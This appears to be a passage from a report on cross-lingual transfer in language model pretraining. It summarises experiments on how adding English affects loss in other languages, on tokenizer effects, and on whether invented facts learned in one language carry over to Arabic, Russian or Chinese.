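Loss is measured in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. If the Chinese-only model had a loss of 1.00 bits per byte and the bilingual model 1.02, transfer would be −2 percent. The longest comparison was at 11 billion Chinese tokens, when the bilingual model had also been trained on 11 billion English tokens.

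Adding English improved predictions of French, made little difference to German, and worsened predictions of Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four tokenizers. The drop for Chinese was probably small, since transfer averaged −0.55 percent over the four languages. Both models had been trained on the same amount of Chinese, so a shortage of Chinese text can't explain the drop. The more likely cause is that Chinese had to share the model's parameters with English. Transfer in the other direction was also negative, averaging −2.64 percent for English, so on average adding another language worsened predictions of English more than adding English worsened predictions of the other languages.

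The researchers trained only one model for each combination and did not test larger models, which might have enough capacity for both languages. Arabic and Chinese also differ from English in much more than script, so these results cannot show that script is the cause. Still, this is the most direct evidence here for the claim that training on English harms a model's Chinese, and it suggests that the effect on predicting text is small. We can infer little from it about knowledge or reasoning, which a model could gain from English without predicting Chinese sentences any better.

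In the same study, given the same number of tokens, models using the five-language tokenizer read 20 to 48 percent more text than models using the 419-language one, depending on the language. When von Rad and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of text, the five-language tokenizer's advantage shrank from 0.021 to 0.017 bits per byte in English and from 0.034 to 0.028 in Arabic. The extra text therefore explained less than a fifth of the advantage, and the rest came from how the tokenizer split the text. For each kind of tokenizer, both models used the same one, so this difference does not distort the measure of transfer.

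### Facts learned in one language

A bilingual model might still benefit from English by learning facts in English and using them in Chinese. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this for English paired with Arabic and with Russian, but not with Chinese. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted texts stating them into the training data. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, so the researchers knew exactly where a model could have learned it.

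After pretraining, multiple-choice questions tested the facts in both languages. The researchers estimated how much accuracy in one language rose with each appearance of a fact in that language, and how much it rose with each appearance in the other. Their measure is the ratio of the two:

score = 100 × (gain per appearance in the other language) / (gain per appearance in the language of the question).

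A score of 100 percent means the language of the text makes no difference, and 0 means a fact learned in one language is no help in the other. A model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9 percent for English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, and 1.9 percent for English and Russian. At 0.9 percent, 1,000 appearances of a fact in the other language help about as much as nine in the language of the question. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9 percent for English and Arabic. The bilingual models still predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so better prediction did not mean that knowledge was shared.

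To find the reason, Gaber and colleagues made a copy of English that differed from the original only in its token numbers. "Cat", for example, might be token 5 in one version and token 65,541 in the other. The score was −2.6 percent, effectively zero, and a larger model did no better. The two versions remained separate because the model had no information that tokens 5 and 65,541 meant the same thing. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the score rose to 82.7 percent. When the tokens shared a fifth, it was 8.6 percent.

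They then replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The score rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. The same method raised the Russian score from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating the words did not help (−0.3 percent), and neither did pairing Arabic words with the wrong English words (3.0 percent). The languages therefore need shared tokens with the same meaning, not just a shared alphabet.

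Chinese and English share few meaningful tokens apart from numbers, names and borrowed terms, so facts probably carry over poorly between them. Von Rad and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in bilingual models. For facts a model knew in both languages, they switched off the 100 neurons (internal units) that mattered most to the answer in one language and measured how much less likely the correct answer became in the other. They compared this loss with the loss from switching off the other language's own top 100 neurons, after allowing for the effect of neurons tied to unrelated facts. By this measure, English shared more with German and French than with Arabic and Chinese. A tokenizer better suited to the language raised sharing for Arabic from 0.10 to 0.33, where 1 means complete sharing, but made no consistent difference for Chinese. The researchers suggest that a fairly small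 set of characters already covers most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary adds little.

Reasoning may explain why models trained mostly on English, such as gpt-oss-120b, score well in Chinese despite these results. The experiments tested models straight after pretraining, without letting them reason before answering. A large reasoning model can translate a Chinese question, recall the fact in English and translate the answer back, so its Chinese score would benefit from its English knowledge even if pretraining had stored the facts separately for each language. Repeating the invented-facts experiment with Chinese, once with direct answers and once with reasoning allowed, would show how much of the benefit comes from reasoning and how much from facts shared between languages during pretraining.
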